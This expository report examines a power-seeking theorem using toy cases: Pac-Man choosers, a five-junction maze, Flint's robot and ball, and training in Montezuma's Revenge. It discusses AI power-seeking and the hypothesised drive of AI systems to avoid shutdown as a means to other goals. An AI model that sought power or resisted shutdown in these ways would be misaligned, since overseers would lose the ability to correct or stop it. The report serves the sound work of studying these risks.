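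*Discovering Agents* (2022) uses a different test, defining an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different consequences. A rock that happens to block water in a useful place fails this test because it would not adapt. Suppose someone builds the numbered chooser as a switch that turns Pac-Man left at 1 and right at any other number, and then moves the ghost to the right and the fruits to the left. The switch still turns right at five numbers out of six, and Pac-Man now dies at all five. A utility maximiser informed of the change would turn the other way whenever the same outcome as before had the highest utility.

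*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) uses a definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. The paper argues that whether a system meets these conditions depends on choices such as where to draw the boundary and how to understand the goal. An observer could therefore say that the numbered chooser has the goal of following its table. But its retargetability would be no reason to prefer that description to a plain account of the table.

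Goal-directed systems can also fail the formal definition of retargetability. For example, a Pac-Man player might hunt down the ghost from any starting point in the maze and find a way around every obstacle, whatever its parameter is. This player is much more goal-directed than the numbered chooser, but it is not retargetable from the ghost to the fruits, because no parameter value makes it pursue the fruits instead.

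### Is the condition too easy to meet?

Anything that follows from retargetability alone must also be true of the random and always-B choosers, so nothing alarming can follow from it alone. Thorstad makes a related complaint under the heading "Nothing from nothing", citing work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow: showing that agents will seek power in any troubling way requires substantive assumptions about their nature and motivations. He mainly criticizes the 2021 theorem, and the missing assumptions he mentions include how well an agent can learn and what environment it trains in. The choosers support the same complaint about the 2022 condition.

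A defender can accept all this and deny that it is a fault. The pigeonhole principle's breadth is a merit. It guarantees that at least two of any 13 people were born in the same month, and it applies equally well to letters in pigeonholes. In any particular use, the explanation comes from showing that there are more things than places to put them. Turner and Tadepalli likewise present their criterion as "simple and broad", and they use the choosers to build intuition before turning to harder cases. They value it because it lets people reason about most parameter settings even when computing what a system would do at any one of them is impractical. For instance, nobody can write down a formula for what a reinforcement-learning process will produce from a given reward function, but it may still be possible to argue that swapping two rewards would redirect the result.

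This reply works only where one can show that a system meets the condition without first establishing the conclusion. That is possible for the utility maximiser, because although there are infinitely many ways to assign utilities to the ghost, the cherry and the apple, a short argument about swapping two of them covers every case. The always-B chooser meets the condition only because it always picks B, which is already a stronger result than the theorem's conclusion. Checking the condition for the numbered chooser means reading the rule's table, which contains the five-to-one ratio. The random chooser favours fruit because there are two fruits and one ghost. That explanation is informative, but it gives the probability of 2/3 directly, without using retargeting.

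Turner and Tadepalli's contrast between two learning algorithms is better evidence for the defender. They say that DQN, an algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to learn to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, whatever rewards it gets for collecting items. Swapping those rewards therefore can't redirect it to other rooms. They expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much more of the game, to be highly retargetable. Here the condition separates two real systems because they explore differently, and that reason is informative in a way that the numbered chooser's table is not.

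They also concede that retargetability over single actions seems less concerning, and less useful in practice, than retargetability over final outcomes. That concession makes the random player's first move much less of a problem for the account. It also means that the worrying cases are those in which a system can reach distant outcomes, and the explanation of why Go-Explore meets the condition relies on that ability. A defender who gives this explanation relies on more than the theorem's minimal assumptions, and has to say whether a system can have the ability without being goal-directed.

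## Minimisers, satisficers and other rules that use utilities

The random, numbered and constant choosers don't use a utility function. Most of the other procedures in Turner and Tadepalli's paper take one as their parameter, so a critic may suspect that this reintroduces desire into the account. Proposition A.11, in the paper's appendix, is a good test of this suspicion because it covers rules that use the same utilities in very different ways, including one that always picks the worst option available.

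### Six rules and one set of numbers

The rules choose among options that may be gambles. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In Pac-Man every option has one certain outcome, so its expected utility is that outcome's utility.

- A maximiser picks the option with the highest expected utility.
- A minimiser picks the option with the lowest.
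- A Boltzmann chooser picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(u/T), where u is the option's expected utility and T is a positive number called the temperature. At low temperatures it nearly always picks the best option, and at high ones it picks almost at random.
- A best-of-k chooser draws k options at random, possibly the same one more than once, and picks the best of them.
- A satisficer picks at random among all the options whose expected utility reaches some threshold.
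- A quantiliser ranks the options by expected utility and picks at random from a top fraction of them, such as the top tenth.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that each of these rules has the most-settings tendency towards B with strength n, provided that B contains n copies of A and the swaps that produce the copies leave the full set of options unchanged. The fruits contain two copies of death by ghost, so n is 2 in Pac-Man. Four of the rules give these chances of death:

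| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Maximiser | Minimiser | Boltzmann (T = 1) | Satisficer (threshold 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.993 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | under 0.001 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.993 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 | under 0.001 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 1/2 |

Turner and Tadepalli write that two thirds of the arrangements strictly favour the fruits under all four rules. This is right for the maximiser, the minimiser and the Boltzmann chooser, but not for the satisficer. With a threshold of 3, the outcomes worth 10 and 5 both qualify. In the four arrangements where the ghost is one of them, exactly one fruit also qualifies, so the character has an even chance of dying and the arrangement is a tie. Only the two arrangements in which the ghost is worth 0 strictly favour the fruits. The proposition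 still holds, because it requires only that at least twice as many arrangements favour the fruits as favour the ghost, and none favours the ghost.

The counts change with the threshold. At a threshold of 7, only the outcome worth 10 qualifies, so the satisficer behaves like the maximiser. At 0, every outcome qualifies, so it behaves like the random chooser and favours the fruits in all six arrangements. Above 10, no outcome qualifies, so the paper's definition sets both probabilities to zero and all six arrangements tie.

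The chance of death averages 1/3 in every column of the table. The average must be 1/3 for any rule that always picks an outcome based only on the utilities. Across the six arrangements, each outcome has each utility equally often, with the remaining two utilities going to the other two outcomes, so the rule must pick all three outcomes equally often. The rules differ in which arrangements lead to death, but if every arrangement is equally likely, none of them is safer than choosing at random.

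### When having more options is not enough

The condition about copies is stricter than a comparison of sizes, but the two are nearly equivalent when every option leads to a single outcome with certainty. For example, if Pac-Man could die in two ways and eat any of five fruits, the fruits would contain two copies of the deaths, with one fruit left over.

When options are gambles, a larger set can fail to contain a copy of a smaller one. Suppose turning right now leads to a choice between two doors instead of fruit. Behind one, the character has a 60% chance of getting the cherry and a 40% chance of getting the apple. Behind the other, the probabilities are reversed. Turning left still means certain death. The right has two options and the left has one, but relabelling outcomes can't turn a certainty into a gamble, so the right contains no copy of the left.

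The tendency then depends on the exact utilities. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, a maximiser still survives in four of the six arrangements, because when the ghost is worth 5, the better door is worth slightly more, at 0.6 × 10 = 6. With utilities of 10, 9 and 0, the maximiser dies in four arrangements, because the better door is still worth only 6 when the ghost is worth 9.

Outside games, options rarely match one another exactly under a relabelling. This probably limits the proposition more than its list of rules does.

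### Any rule that depends only on expected utilities

Theorem A.13 extends the result from the listed rules to every rule whose choice probabilities depend only on the options' expected utilities. The conditions on copies and swaps stay the same.

Suppose that in some setting such a rule picks the ghost with probability 0.7 and a fruit with probability 0.3. If the ghost and the cherry swap utilities, the rule's inputs are the same three numbers as before, so it picks the cherry with probability 0.7. The chance of eating some fruit is therefore at least 0.7. The ghost now has the chance the cherry had before, which is at most 0.3. The swap turns a setting that favours death into one that favours survival, and swapping the utilities of the ghost and the apple does the same.

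Theorem 3.6 also requires that these two swaps never lead to the same setting. Suppose they did, with the ghost–cherry swap starting from setting X and the ghost–apple swap from setting Y, where X and Y both favour death. In the shared result, the apple is as likely as the ghost was at Y, because the ghost–apple swap exchanged them. It is also as likely as the apple was at X, because the ghost–cherry swap didn't affect the apple. The apple was less likely than the ghost at X, so the ghost was less likely at Y than at X. The same reasoning about the cherry shows that the ghost was less likely at X than at Y. Both can't be true, so the two swaps always give different settings.

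The argument does not require the rule to prefer high utilities. The theorem also covers a rule that picks only options worth exactly 1, and picks nothing if there are none. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, this rule never acts, so all six arrangements tie. If a 1 replaces the 10, the character dies in the two arrangements where the ghost is worth 1 and eats a fruit in the other four. The theorem covers mixtures of rules too, such as tossing a coin to decide whether to maximise or minimise, because the probability of each choice still depends only on expected utilities.

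The theorem may not apply to a rule if something other than utility influences its choices. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilisers as a safer alternative to maximisers. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a maximiser's utility function may leave out things its operators care about. For example, a maximiser tasked with making money on the stock market might cause a crash along the way.

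A quantiliser starts from a base distribution, which gives each option a probability before the options are ranked. Proposition A.11 assumes that this distribution is uniform. Suppose instead that it gives the ghost 80% and each fruit 10%, and that the quantiliser draws from the top half of the probability. The ghost then takes up all 50 percentage points of the top half if it ranks first, 40 if it ranks second and 30 if it ranks last, so death is more likely than survival in all six rankings.

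Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the tendency towards B holds whenever the base distribution gives every option in B at least as much probability as any option in A. An uneven base can help the designers if it gives little probability to options that require power. The theorem also does not cover a system that copies what people do, since its choices depend on their example and not on utilities.

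### A system that acts against its numbers

If the utilities were the system's desires, with 10 for what it wanted most and 0 for what it wanted least, the minimiser would always act against them. In the four arrangements where the character survives, it would eat the fruit it wanted least, and it would die only when death was what it wanted least. Yet its most-settings tendency is exactly as strong as the maximiser's.

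Getting what one wants therefore cannot explain the tendency under both rules. The theorem relies on a property the rules share. Each number is attached to an outcome, designers can move it to another outcome, and the choice moves with it.

Colours could replace the utilities. Suppose a designer puts a red, a blue and a green sticker on the three outcomes, and the rule picks the outcome with the red one. The red sticker is on the ghost in two of the six arrangements and on a fruit in the other four. The colours have no order, so it would be strange to read them as degrees of desire, but the ghost–cherry and ghost–apple swaps work just as they did with utilities.

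The paper also allows parameters that could hardly be the system's desires. For every rule on the list except the quantiliser, Turner and Tadepalli prove the tendency for probability distributions over utility functions as well as for single ones. Such a distribution might give a 50% chance to utilities of 10, 5 and 0 and a 50% chance to 0, 5 and 10. It could describe a designer's uncertainty about which utility function the system will end up with. Permuting the outcomes rearranges every utility function in the distribution, and the same counting argument applies.

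This argument is only about what the proof uses, so it doesn't show that the systems covered by the theorem have no desires. A maximiser that stores and consults its utilities may well have desires, but the proof would apply to it in the same way as to the sticker rule.

### Does the minimiser just want the opposite?

A critic can reply that the minimiser does have desires, and that the analyst has written them down with the wrong sign. Picking the lowest of 10, 5 and 0 is the same as picking the highest of −10, −5 and 0. When route-planning software minimises travel time, we take it to prefer short journeys, not to want long ones and act against its wishes.

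Turner and Tadepalli mention the same equivalence, but they take it as a clue that the tendency doesn't depend on optimality. The critic argues from it that the minimiser is really a maximiser, so the minimiser is no evidence that the theorem doesn't require desire.

The redescription has real content because the negated utilities are settled before the minimiser acts, and anyone who knows them can predict its choice. A utility function made up afterwards to fit whatever the system did would not allow such a prediction. Philosophers who think that having a desire is just being predictable in this way would count the negated utilities as the minimiser's desires.

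The measure of goal-directedness by MacDermott and colleagues also supports the critic here. It gives a minimiser and a maximiser the same score for the same utility function. For one choice among three options, that score is 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3 and the highest possible. They reason that the measure should reflect how unlikely it is that a system's performance is an accident, and always getting the worst result is as unlikely to be an accident as always getting the best. They also describe a variant that gives negative scores to systems that do worse than random, under which the minimiser would score −1.10 for the original utilities and 1.10 for the negated ones. On either version, the minimiser is strongly goal-directed, so it would be a mistake to present it as a system without goals.

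The redescription also works in reverse, which is a problem for the critic. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The behaviour stays the same if one negates the reward function and also changes the planner so that it treats any reward function as it used to treat that function's negative. An ordinary maximiser is therefore also a minimiser of its negated utilities, so a system that seeks cherries could be described as disliking cherries and always choosing what it dislikes most.

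That description sounds perverse, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't reject it for being more complicated. In any programming language that can express the two reversals briefly, the two descriptions are about equally long.

Armstrong and Mindermann study how to infer what people want from what they do. Someone who loses every game of chess may want to win but play badly, or may want to lose and be succeeding. Economists sometimes infer preferences from choices by assuming that people choose rationally, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that failing at an achievable goal doesn't show that someone wanted to fail. Telling the two cases apart requires assumptions about how rational people are, which can't be learned by observing their behaviour.

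Watching the minimiser at more parameter settings can't show whether it minimises these utilities or maximises their negatives, because both descriptions give the same prediction at every setting. Varying the parameter does rule out some other descriptions, such as Armstrong and Mindermann's example of a planner that ignores its reward function and always behaves in the same way.

Reading the program may not settle what a minimiser wants either. One programmer might write "pick the smallest number" and another "reverse the signs and pick the largest". It is hard to believe that the two programs would want opposite things. So a critic who insists that the minimiser wants the opposite of its utilities is adding an assumption about desire that the theorem does not contain.

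### Rules that fit no single desire

The best-of-k chooser is the easiest of the remaining rules to describe in terms of desires. It maximises the original utilities over whichever options it draws, so the critic doesn't need to attribute any new desires to it.

In Pac-Man, a satisficer with a threshold of 3 behaves like a maximiser that assigns a utility of 1 to every outcome worth at least 3 and 0 to the others, and breaks ties at random. These pass-or-fail utilities describe its behaviour better than the original ones do. For outcomes with original utilities of 10, 5 and 0, the formula of MacDermott and colleagues gives the satisficer a score of 0.20 with those utilities and 0.41 with the pass-or-fail ones.

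But the description fails once gambles are available. An even gamble between the outcomes worth 10 and 0 has an expected utility of 5, so the satisficer is as likely to pick it as the guaranteed outcome worth 10. A maximiser would be indifferent between those two options only if it valued both outcomes equally, and then it would also accept a guaranteed outcome worth 0, which the satisficer never does. The critic could attach the pass-or-fail values directly to options, including gambles, but those values would no longer measure how much the system wants any particular outcome.

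The Boltzmann chooser's behaviour fits two conflicting descriptions of its desires equally well. One can call it a maximiser that makes mistakes, in which case its desires are the original utilities. But its choices are also as random as they can be for the expected utility they achieve, so one can instead say that it never makes mistakes and wants both high utility and unpredictability.

A quantiliser's choice between two options can depend on which other options are available. Suppose it chooses from the top third of its options, with a uniform base distribution. Given three options, it always picks the best. Adding three worse options puts two in the top third, so it now picks the second-best half the time. No fixed utility function can account for this, because a maximiser never picks an option when a better one is available.

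A system that tosses a coin to decide whether to maximise or minimise utility is the clearest case where desires fail to explain behaviour. Offered outcomes worth 10, 5 and 0, it picks the 10 half the time and the 0 half the time. Without the 10, it picks the 5 and the 0 equally often. If desires explained these choices, the system would have to prefer the 0 to the 5 in the first case and value them equally in the second. Anyone who knows about the coin and the two rules can predict both patterns. The system still falls under Theorem A.13. In the six Pac-Man arrangements, it has an even chance of dying in four and is certain to survive in the two where the ghost is worth 5, which is the same count as for the satisficer.

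A redescription does not explain the tendency, even when it fits perfectly. If we describe the minimiser as wanting the negated utilities, we still have to count arrangements to find that it survives in four of the six, and the count relies on the same two swaps. The critic also needs a different account for each rule, with negated utilities for the minimiser, a pass mark for the satisficer and perhaps a taste for unpredictability for the Boltzmann chooser, while the argument about swapping utilities covers all of them.

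A stronger objection for the critic is that the definitions of these rules assume that the chosen option will come about. If the options were distant places in the maze, even a minimiser would have to find its way to the one it chose.

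## A random move, a random destination and a robot with a vase

Each rule so far gets whatever outcome it picks, but a Pac-Man player picks moves, and the outcome depends on where they lead. A player that moves at random usually loses early, because it bumps against walls until a ghost catches it. If it instead picks one of the game's possible endings at random and heads there, it usually has to survive the first level, because most endings come later.

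Turner and Tadepalli draw the same contrast in a footnote about Montezuma's Revenge. Their random procedure picks one of the screens the player could be looking at after 1,000 steps, then follows a policy that leads to that screen, rather than pressing random buttons. They compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, as opposed to turning the steering wheel at random.

The random chooser seemed to show that a retargetable procedure needs no goals. But a critic could reply that when the outcomes are far away, the procedure must also be able to reach the one it randomly picks. The rule for picking outcomes may then have no goals only because the analyst, by counting distant destinations as outcomes, has already assumed goal-directed behavior.

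### Five turns to safety

A maze invented for this report shows how large the difference can be. Pac-Man faces five junctions in a row. At each one, one turn leads to a ghost and the other leads onwards. The onward turn at the fifth junction leads to a room with a cherry, an apple, an orange and a strawberry, where Pac-Man eats one fruit and the game ends. Four of the five possible outcomes require survival.

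A player that tosses a coin at every junction survives with probability (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, but one that picks one of the five outcomes at random and goes there survives 4 times in 5.

Let A be death and B the four fruits, and let the parameter be a list of five different utilities, one for each outcome. The coin-tosser ignores the list, so at every setting it has a 31/32 chance of death and a 1/32 chance of fruit. No permutation can turn a setting that favours death into one that favours fruit, so the coin-tosser is not retargetable from death to fruit, although it is trivially retargetable in the other direction.

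A maximiser that knows the way is retargetable by four permutations, because the ghost's utility can be swapped with that of any of the four fruits. It survives in 96 of the 120 arrangements. But suppose it is clumsy and takes its intended turn at each junction only some of the time.

| Player | Average chance of survival | Largest n, from death to fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin at each junction | 3% | not retargetable |
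| Goes to a random destination | 80% | no limit |
| Maximiser, always turns as intended | 80% | 4 |
| Maximiser, turns as intended 90% of the time | 47% | 4 |
| Maximiser, turns as intended 80% of the time | 26% | not retargetable |

The three maximisers use the same rule for choosing an outcome and differ only in how reliably they reach it. When a fruit has the highest utility, the player must make five intended turns in a row to reach it. At 90% reliability per turn, it succeeds 59% of the time, so these settings favour fruit. At 80%, it succeeds 33% of the time, so even these settings favour death. The changeover comes at about 87%, or about 97% with 20 junctions. The theorem depends only on how many settings favour each outcome, not on how strongly, so the 90% player has the full four-to-one tendency towards survival even though it dies in slightly more than half of its games if all arrangements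 are equally likely.

Retargetability over distant outcomes therefore depends on skill as well as on how the player chooses. The 80% player always aims for the outcome with the highest utility, but it fails the formal test because it is too clumsy. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a related problem for attempts to measure goal-directedness from behaviour. It argues that a measure has to distinguish being directed at a goal from being able to reach it, or random wandering may look the same as pursuing cheese.

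### When moves and destinations pull apart

Turner and Tadepalli give a case in which the choice of outcomes reverses the tendency. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge will die unless its first action is to go down. If the analyst treats the five available actions as the outcomes and gives each a different reward, a player that takes the action with the highest reward will choose something other than down, and die, in four fifths of the possible arrangements of those rewards.

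The analyst could instead attach rewards to the places where the player might end up. Most reward functions then make it optimal to go down and stay alive, because a dead player can't reach most of those places. The same counting argument predicts survival or death, depending on what the analyst counts as an outcome.

A defender can reply that the choice isn't arbitrary, because people who worry about shutdown care about where a system ends up, not its first move. That is a good reason to study final outcomes, but it also supports the critic, because something then has to get the system to its destination.

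### Flint's robot, ball and tree

Flint's stricter sense of "retargetable" includes this ability to reach a destination. *The ground of optimization* illustrates it with a robot that moves a vase to a certain spot. The system is retargetable because changing a few of the robot's memory registers changes the target spot, and the room containing the robot and the vase then tends towards the new arrangement.

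A ball in a valley counts as an optimising system because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even if someone pushes it on the way. But it isn't retargetable, because in general no microscopic change will make it come to rest somewhere else.

Flint places a tree between the two. A tree keeps growing towards its full size after someone cuts off branches, and it may even sprout a new trunk if someone cuts it down. To make it grow towards a different target, such as leaves of another shape, one would have to make a tiny change to the genetic code in all of its many cells at once. An earlier edit, to the single cell from which the tree grows, could have the same effect.

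The 2022 definition drops Flint's requirements that the altered system be an optimising system and that the alteration be small. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, which applies Flint's ideas to a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, keeps both requirements. Turner and Tadepalli require only permutations that reverse an inequality between two numbers, although each permutation must work at every setting that favours A.

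To see the effect of the first omission, suppose the robot can put the vase in any of ten places, and a register holds the number of the chosen place. Suppose also that a conveyor belt has ten settings, each of which carries the vase a fixed distance. Let A be the first place and B the other nine. Both machines are retargetable from A to B by nine permutations, and the theorem gives the same nine-to-one ratio for both. But if someone nudges the vase on the way, the robot retrieves it and still puts it in the chosen place, while the belt delivers it to the wrong one, so only the robot is retargetable in Flint's sense.

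### Giving the ball a dial

Without the second requirement, even the ball can pass. Suppose someone stretches a rubber sheet over a ring of five posts and lowers one of them, so that a ball placed on the sheet rolls to the low post. Let the parameter be the list of post heights, A the first post and B the other four. If the first post is the low one, swapping its height with that of any other post makes the ball roll to that other post. The ball is therefore retargetable from A to B by four permutations, and it ends up in B at four of the five settings, the same ratio as for the random destination in the maze.

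The ball is the same, but the analyst has made the shape of the ground a parameter, whereas Flint treated it as part of the system and asked what a tiny change would do. *Discovering Agents* makes a similar complaint about Flint's own proposal. It isn't clear how redirectability could identify which part of a system makes the decisions, because intervening on almost any part changes the outcome.

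This freedom also affects what counts as the source of an action. According to *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, a system can have two plausible sets of causal variables, one of which identifies an agent in it while the other rules it out. Critics say this view makes agency a property of the observer's perspective. One critical paper, *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026), proposes looking at how a system handles information instead. Anything with the potential for agency, on this account, must at least take in outside information through some sensory mechanism and process it. The ball and the sheet have no sensors, so they fail this condition no matter what the analyst calls the parameter.

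Someone applying the theorem could make the choice of parameter less arbitrary by varying only what designers set. The reward function is a natural candidate for a system that engineers train by reinforcement learning. A ball in an ordinary valley has no such parameter, because nobody sets the shape of the ground. But this restriction doesn't bring back Flint's other requirement, since designers also control the settings of the conveyor belt.

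Flint's definition doesn't rule out mindless systems either. Suppose an engineer puts a motor under each post and lets a memory register determine which post goes down. Changing a few bits now sends the ball to a different post, and the ball still gets there from anywhere on the sheet, even after a push. The apparatus is retargetable in Flint's sense, and gravity moves the ball to its target.

Gravity can't get the ball past a barrier across the valley, though. Flint imagines adding an intelligent robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom, so it would lift the ball over the barrier. The essay treats the difference between the ball alone and the ball with the robot as one of degree, because the second system overcomes a wider range of disturbances. The second system is also easier to redirect, since flipping one sign in the robot's code could make it carry the ball to the highest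 point instead.

### Does the bottleneck require steering?

The critic can now argue that reaching the larger set of outcomes often takes steering. In many environments that set lies behind a bottleneck, a sequence of moves that a random mover rarely completes, so a procedure that reaches it for most parameter settings must make the right moves. The critic counts such steering as goal-directedness and concludes that any result about power-seeking over these outcomes presupposes a goal-directed system, even though no such system appears in Theorem 3.6.

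The five junctions support the first part of this argument, because a player has to make the right moves far more often than chance would allow. But making the right moves doesn't always require steering. Suppose someone who knows the maze records the five safe turns on a tape, and a player replays the tape and then eats whichever fruit has the highest utility. This player survives at every setting without registering anything about the ghosts. It isn't goal-directed in the behavioural sense, because it can't correct for a disturbance. If someone moved it forward one junction before the start, its turns would no longer match the maze.

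The tape works only because the maze never changes. If a separate coin toss for each junction decided before every game which turn led to the ghost, the tape would succeed 1 time in 32, as would random turns or any other player whose turns don't depend on where the ghosts are. A player that looks for the ghost and turns the other way would still survive every game. So in the changing maze, a player can favour fruit for most settings only by responding to its surroundings, and the critic is right that this is steering.

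MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness gives the tape different scores in the two mazes. With a utility function that gives 1 for any fruit and 0 for death, the tape and the player that watches for ghosts both score 3.47 in the fixed maze, which is the natural logarithm of 2 for each of the five junctions. In the changing maze, the watching player still scores 3.47, but the tape scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes behaviour only in the situations a system meets. They suggest that the system's response to interventions might distinguish true goals from ones that merely happen to fit.

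They also ran an experiment that supports the idea behind the bottleneck argument. It used CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares where the player must cross from one top corner to the other without stepping onto a cliff along the top row, while wind sometimes pushes it a square further up than intended. When the goal was a single square, the best possible player scored 37.8. The score fell to 21.4 with two goal squares and 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. Their explanation is that doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation when more ways of playing do well. Similarly, getting through a narrow bottleneck repeatedly is evidence of steering because few ways of moving achieve it.

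The critic's argument therefore succeeds for changing environments, which include most places where anyone would use an AI system. Showing that a real system satisfies the theorem's condition over distant outcomes requires an appeal to goal-directedness. But the argument establishes only that behavioural goal-directedness is needed. In the changing maze, two instructions are enough: turn towards the ghost if its utility is the highest on the list, and otherwise turn away from it. With a third instruction to pick the best fruit, the player is retargetable by four permutations, even though it has no map and makes no plan.

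An agent needs more in larger environments. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment if it performs well enough across a sufficiently diverse set of simple goal-directed tasks, such as steering the environment into a desired state. "Well enough" means that the agent never falls short of the best possible performance by more than a set amount. The proof recovers the model from what the agent does when given different goals. Similarly, on the small scale of the fixed maze, someone who watched a skilled player head for the cherry in one game could work out the safe turn at every junction.

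*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and to agents that can't observe everything, using goals that combine only two subgoals. It describes the original result as covering "communicating" environments, which usually means that an agent can get from any state to any other. A maze where death ends the game isn't communicating, nor is a world with permanent shutdown, so the original theorem doesn't directly cover the choices that matter most for power-seeking. Where the theorem applies, it supports attributing something like beliefs to the agent, but not desires, because the goals come from outside as instructions.

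### Would the player act otherwise?

*Discovering Agents* offers a way to examine whether steering needs anything more. It starts from Dennett's idea that agents are "moved by reasons", meaning that an agent acts because it expects an outcome it finds desirable. The formal test requires only that the system would adapt if its actions had different effects.

The main example is a mouse on ice with a square on either side, left and right. The mouse goes the way it chooses 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and otherwise on the left. Heading right gets the cheese 70% of the time, counting both the times the mouse goes right and finds it there and the times it slips left and finds it there. If the ice became slippery enough to send the mouse the wrong way 75% of the time, heading right would succeed only 30% of the time, and the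 mouse would do better to head left and slip right. A mouse that learned of the change, for instance over repeated trials, and switched direction would pass the test.

The player with the ghost-avoiding instructions would not count as an agent in this sense, because it doesn't adapt when its own actions have new effects. Suppose someone rewires its controls so that pressing left moves it right. It still presses the button that used to take it away from the ghost, so whenever its target is a fruit, it runs into the ghost at the first junction. Yet with the original controls it steers around ghosts wherever they appear. Steering is therefore possible without this kind of agency and without whatever desires such agency might involve.

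*Discovering Agents* reaches the same verdict on most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The policy stops changing when training ends, so it wouldn't adapt to new consequences. The training process does pass, because training in the altered environment would have produced a different policy. Similarly, the tape can't adapt, but the tape and its maker together pass, because the maker would have recorded different turns for a different maze. *Discovering Agents* treats this as an insight about simple agents, which often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. A critic looking for the goal-directedness behind the tape's survival can find it in that process.

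The player could pass the test with one more instruction, which would swap the buttons after any game in which the player ran into a ghost while trying to avoid it. If someone rewired its controls, the player would then lose one game and go back to surviving. Whether it now wants to survive, or wants fruit, depends on what counts as a desire. The player has a desire if a desire is only a disposition to adjust one's behaviour to reach an outcome, but on Di Paolo's view it has none, because it has no body to maintain.

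The test can also separate what a system pursues for its own sake from what it pursues as a means. To find out whether the mouse values being on the right-hand square, one can make finding the cheese independent of where the mouse is. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, its position mattered only because of the cheese. Similarly, suppose a Pac-Man player's utilities depend only on which fruit it gets, and it will now get the same fruit whether or not it survives. If it stops adapting its turns to avoid the ghosts, it was surviving for the sake of the fruit. Omohundro and Bostrom expected self-protection to arise in this way, as a means to other goals.

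But the result depends on what the analyst puts into the model. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2024) say in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* that their method discovers agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". If the model includes the direct causes of something the agent values but leaves out the thing itself, the method labels those causes as what the agent values. An analyst who recorded whether Pac-Man survived, but not which fruit it ate, would conclude that the player valued survival for its own sake.

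MacDermott and colleagues also object that the method doesn't define which variables are "mechanisms", meaning variables that determine how other variables behave, such as the slipperiness of the ice. The analyst has to choose which ones to mark. MacDermott and colleagues give two versions of essentially the same causal model of a mouse and its cheese, one with variables marked as mechanisms and one without, and the method finds an agent only in the first.

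## Training a player for Montezuma's Revenge

The maze players follow hand-written rules, but most game-playing systems learn theirs in training. Turner and Tadepalli use Montezuma's Revenge to argue that the theorem can apply to trained systems too. The player starts in a room with a key and locked doors, and other rooms contain swords, torches and amulets.

### The training process and the policy

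In this application, the training process is retargetable, and the policy that comes out of it may or may not seek power. The training process takes a reward function θ and returns a policy. Luck plays a part, so the same reward function can produce different policies on different runs, and each policy has its own chance of leaving the first room. The number that enters the theorem is an average over policies π:

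P(leave | θ) = Σ P(training produces π | θ) × P(π leaves the room)

Suppose that for some reward function, 70% of training runs produce a policy that leaves 90% of the time, and the other 30% produce one that leaves 10% of the time. The average probability of leaving is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%, so a policy trained on this reward function is more likely to leave than not.

Retargeting the training process means training again with different rewards. Swapping two rewards after training doesn't change the policy, because the policy no longer receives rewards. Even a policy that only replays a fixed sequence of actions could come from a retargetable training process.

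### Learning the first action

The simplest case is again the first action, with "down" as A and the other four actions as B. A player that is given the reward for each action and takes the one with the highest reward has a fourfold tendency towards B.

Turner and Tadepalli then consider a learner that has to discover the rewards. It uses a bandit algorithm, which keeps an estimate of each action's reward. On most trials it takes the action with the highest estimate, but with probability ε it tries one of the others. Each action always gives the same reward, and the learner replaces its estimate with the last reward it received, so it needs only one try to learn an action's reward. Training returns a policy that always takes the action with the highest final estimate.

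After T trials, the chance that the learner has never tried the best action is at most (1 − ε/4)^T. With ε = 0.1 and the 100 trials in the paper's example, that is about 8%, so the learner tries the best action in at least about 92% of runs. If "down" has the highest reward, the learner usually settles on "down". If the rewards for "down" and "jump" are then swapped, it usually settles on "jump". The paper concludes that the learner is retargetable by four permutations.

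The learner doesn't need to be this good to show the fourfold tendency. With only ten trials, it would often miss the best action. But if its estimates start equal and it treats the five actions alike, swapping two actions' rewards also swaps its chances of settling on them. That symmetry is enough to produce the tendency, as it was for the best-of-k chooser. The actions are equally easy to discover, since each is one button press away, but the rooms of the game are not, so the quality of the training matters there.

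### The screen after 1,000 steps

To study the rooms, Turner and Tadepalli treat the screen after 1,000 steps as the outcome. A reward function assigns a number to every possible screen, but the player earns a reward only for the final one. Screens that can appear only if the player has left the first room are "leave" screens, and all others are "stay" screens. Turner and Tadepalli don't count the screens of each kind, but they argue that leave screens are far more numerous because they can differ in room, score and items carried.

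A player that always reaches the screen with the highest reward tends to leave, with a strength equal to the number of leave screens divided by the number of stay screens, rounded down. Suppose there were 10 stay screens and 1,005 leave screens. The leave screens would form 100 separate batches of 10, with 5 left over, and a different permutation would swap the rewards of the stay screens with those of each batch. The strength would therefore be 100, and at most one arrangement of the rewards in 101 would favour staying.

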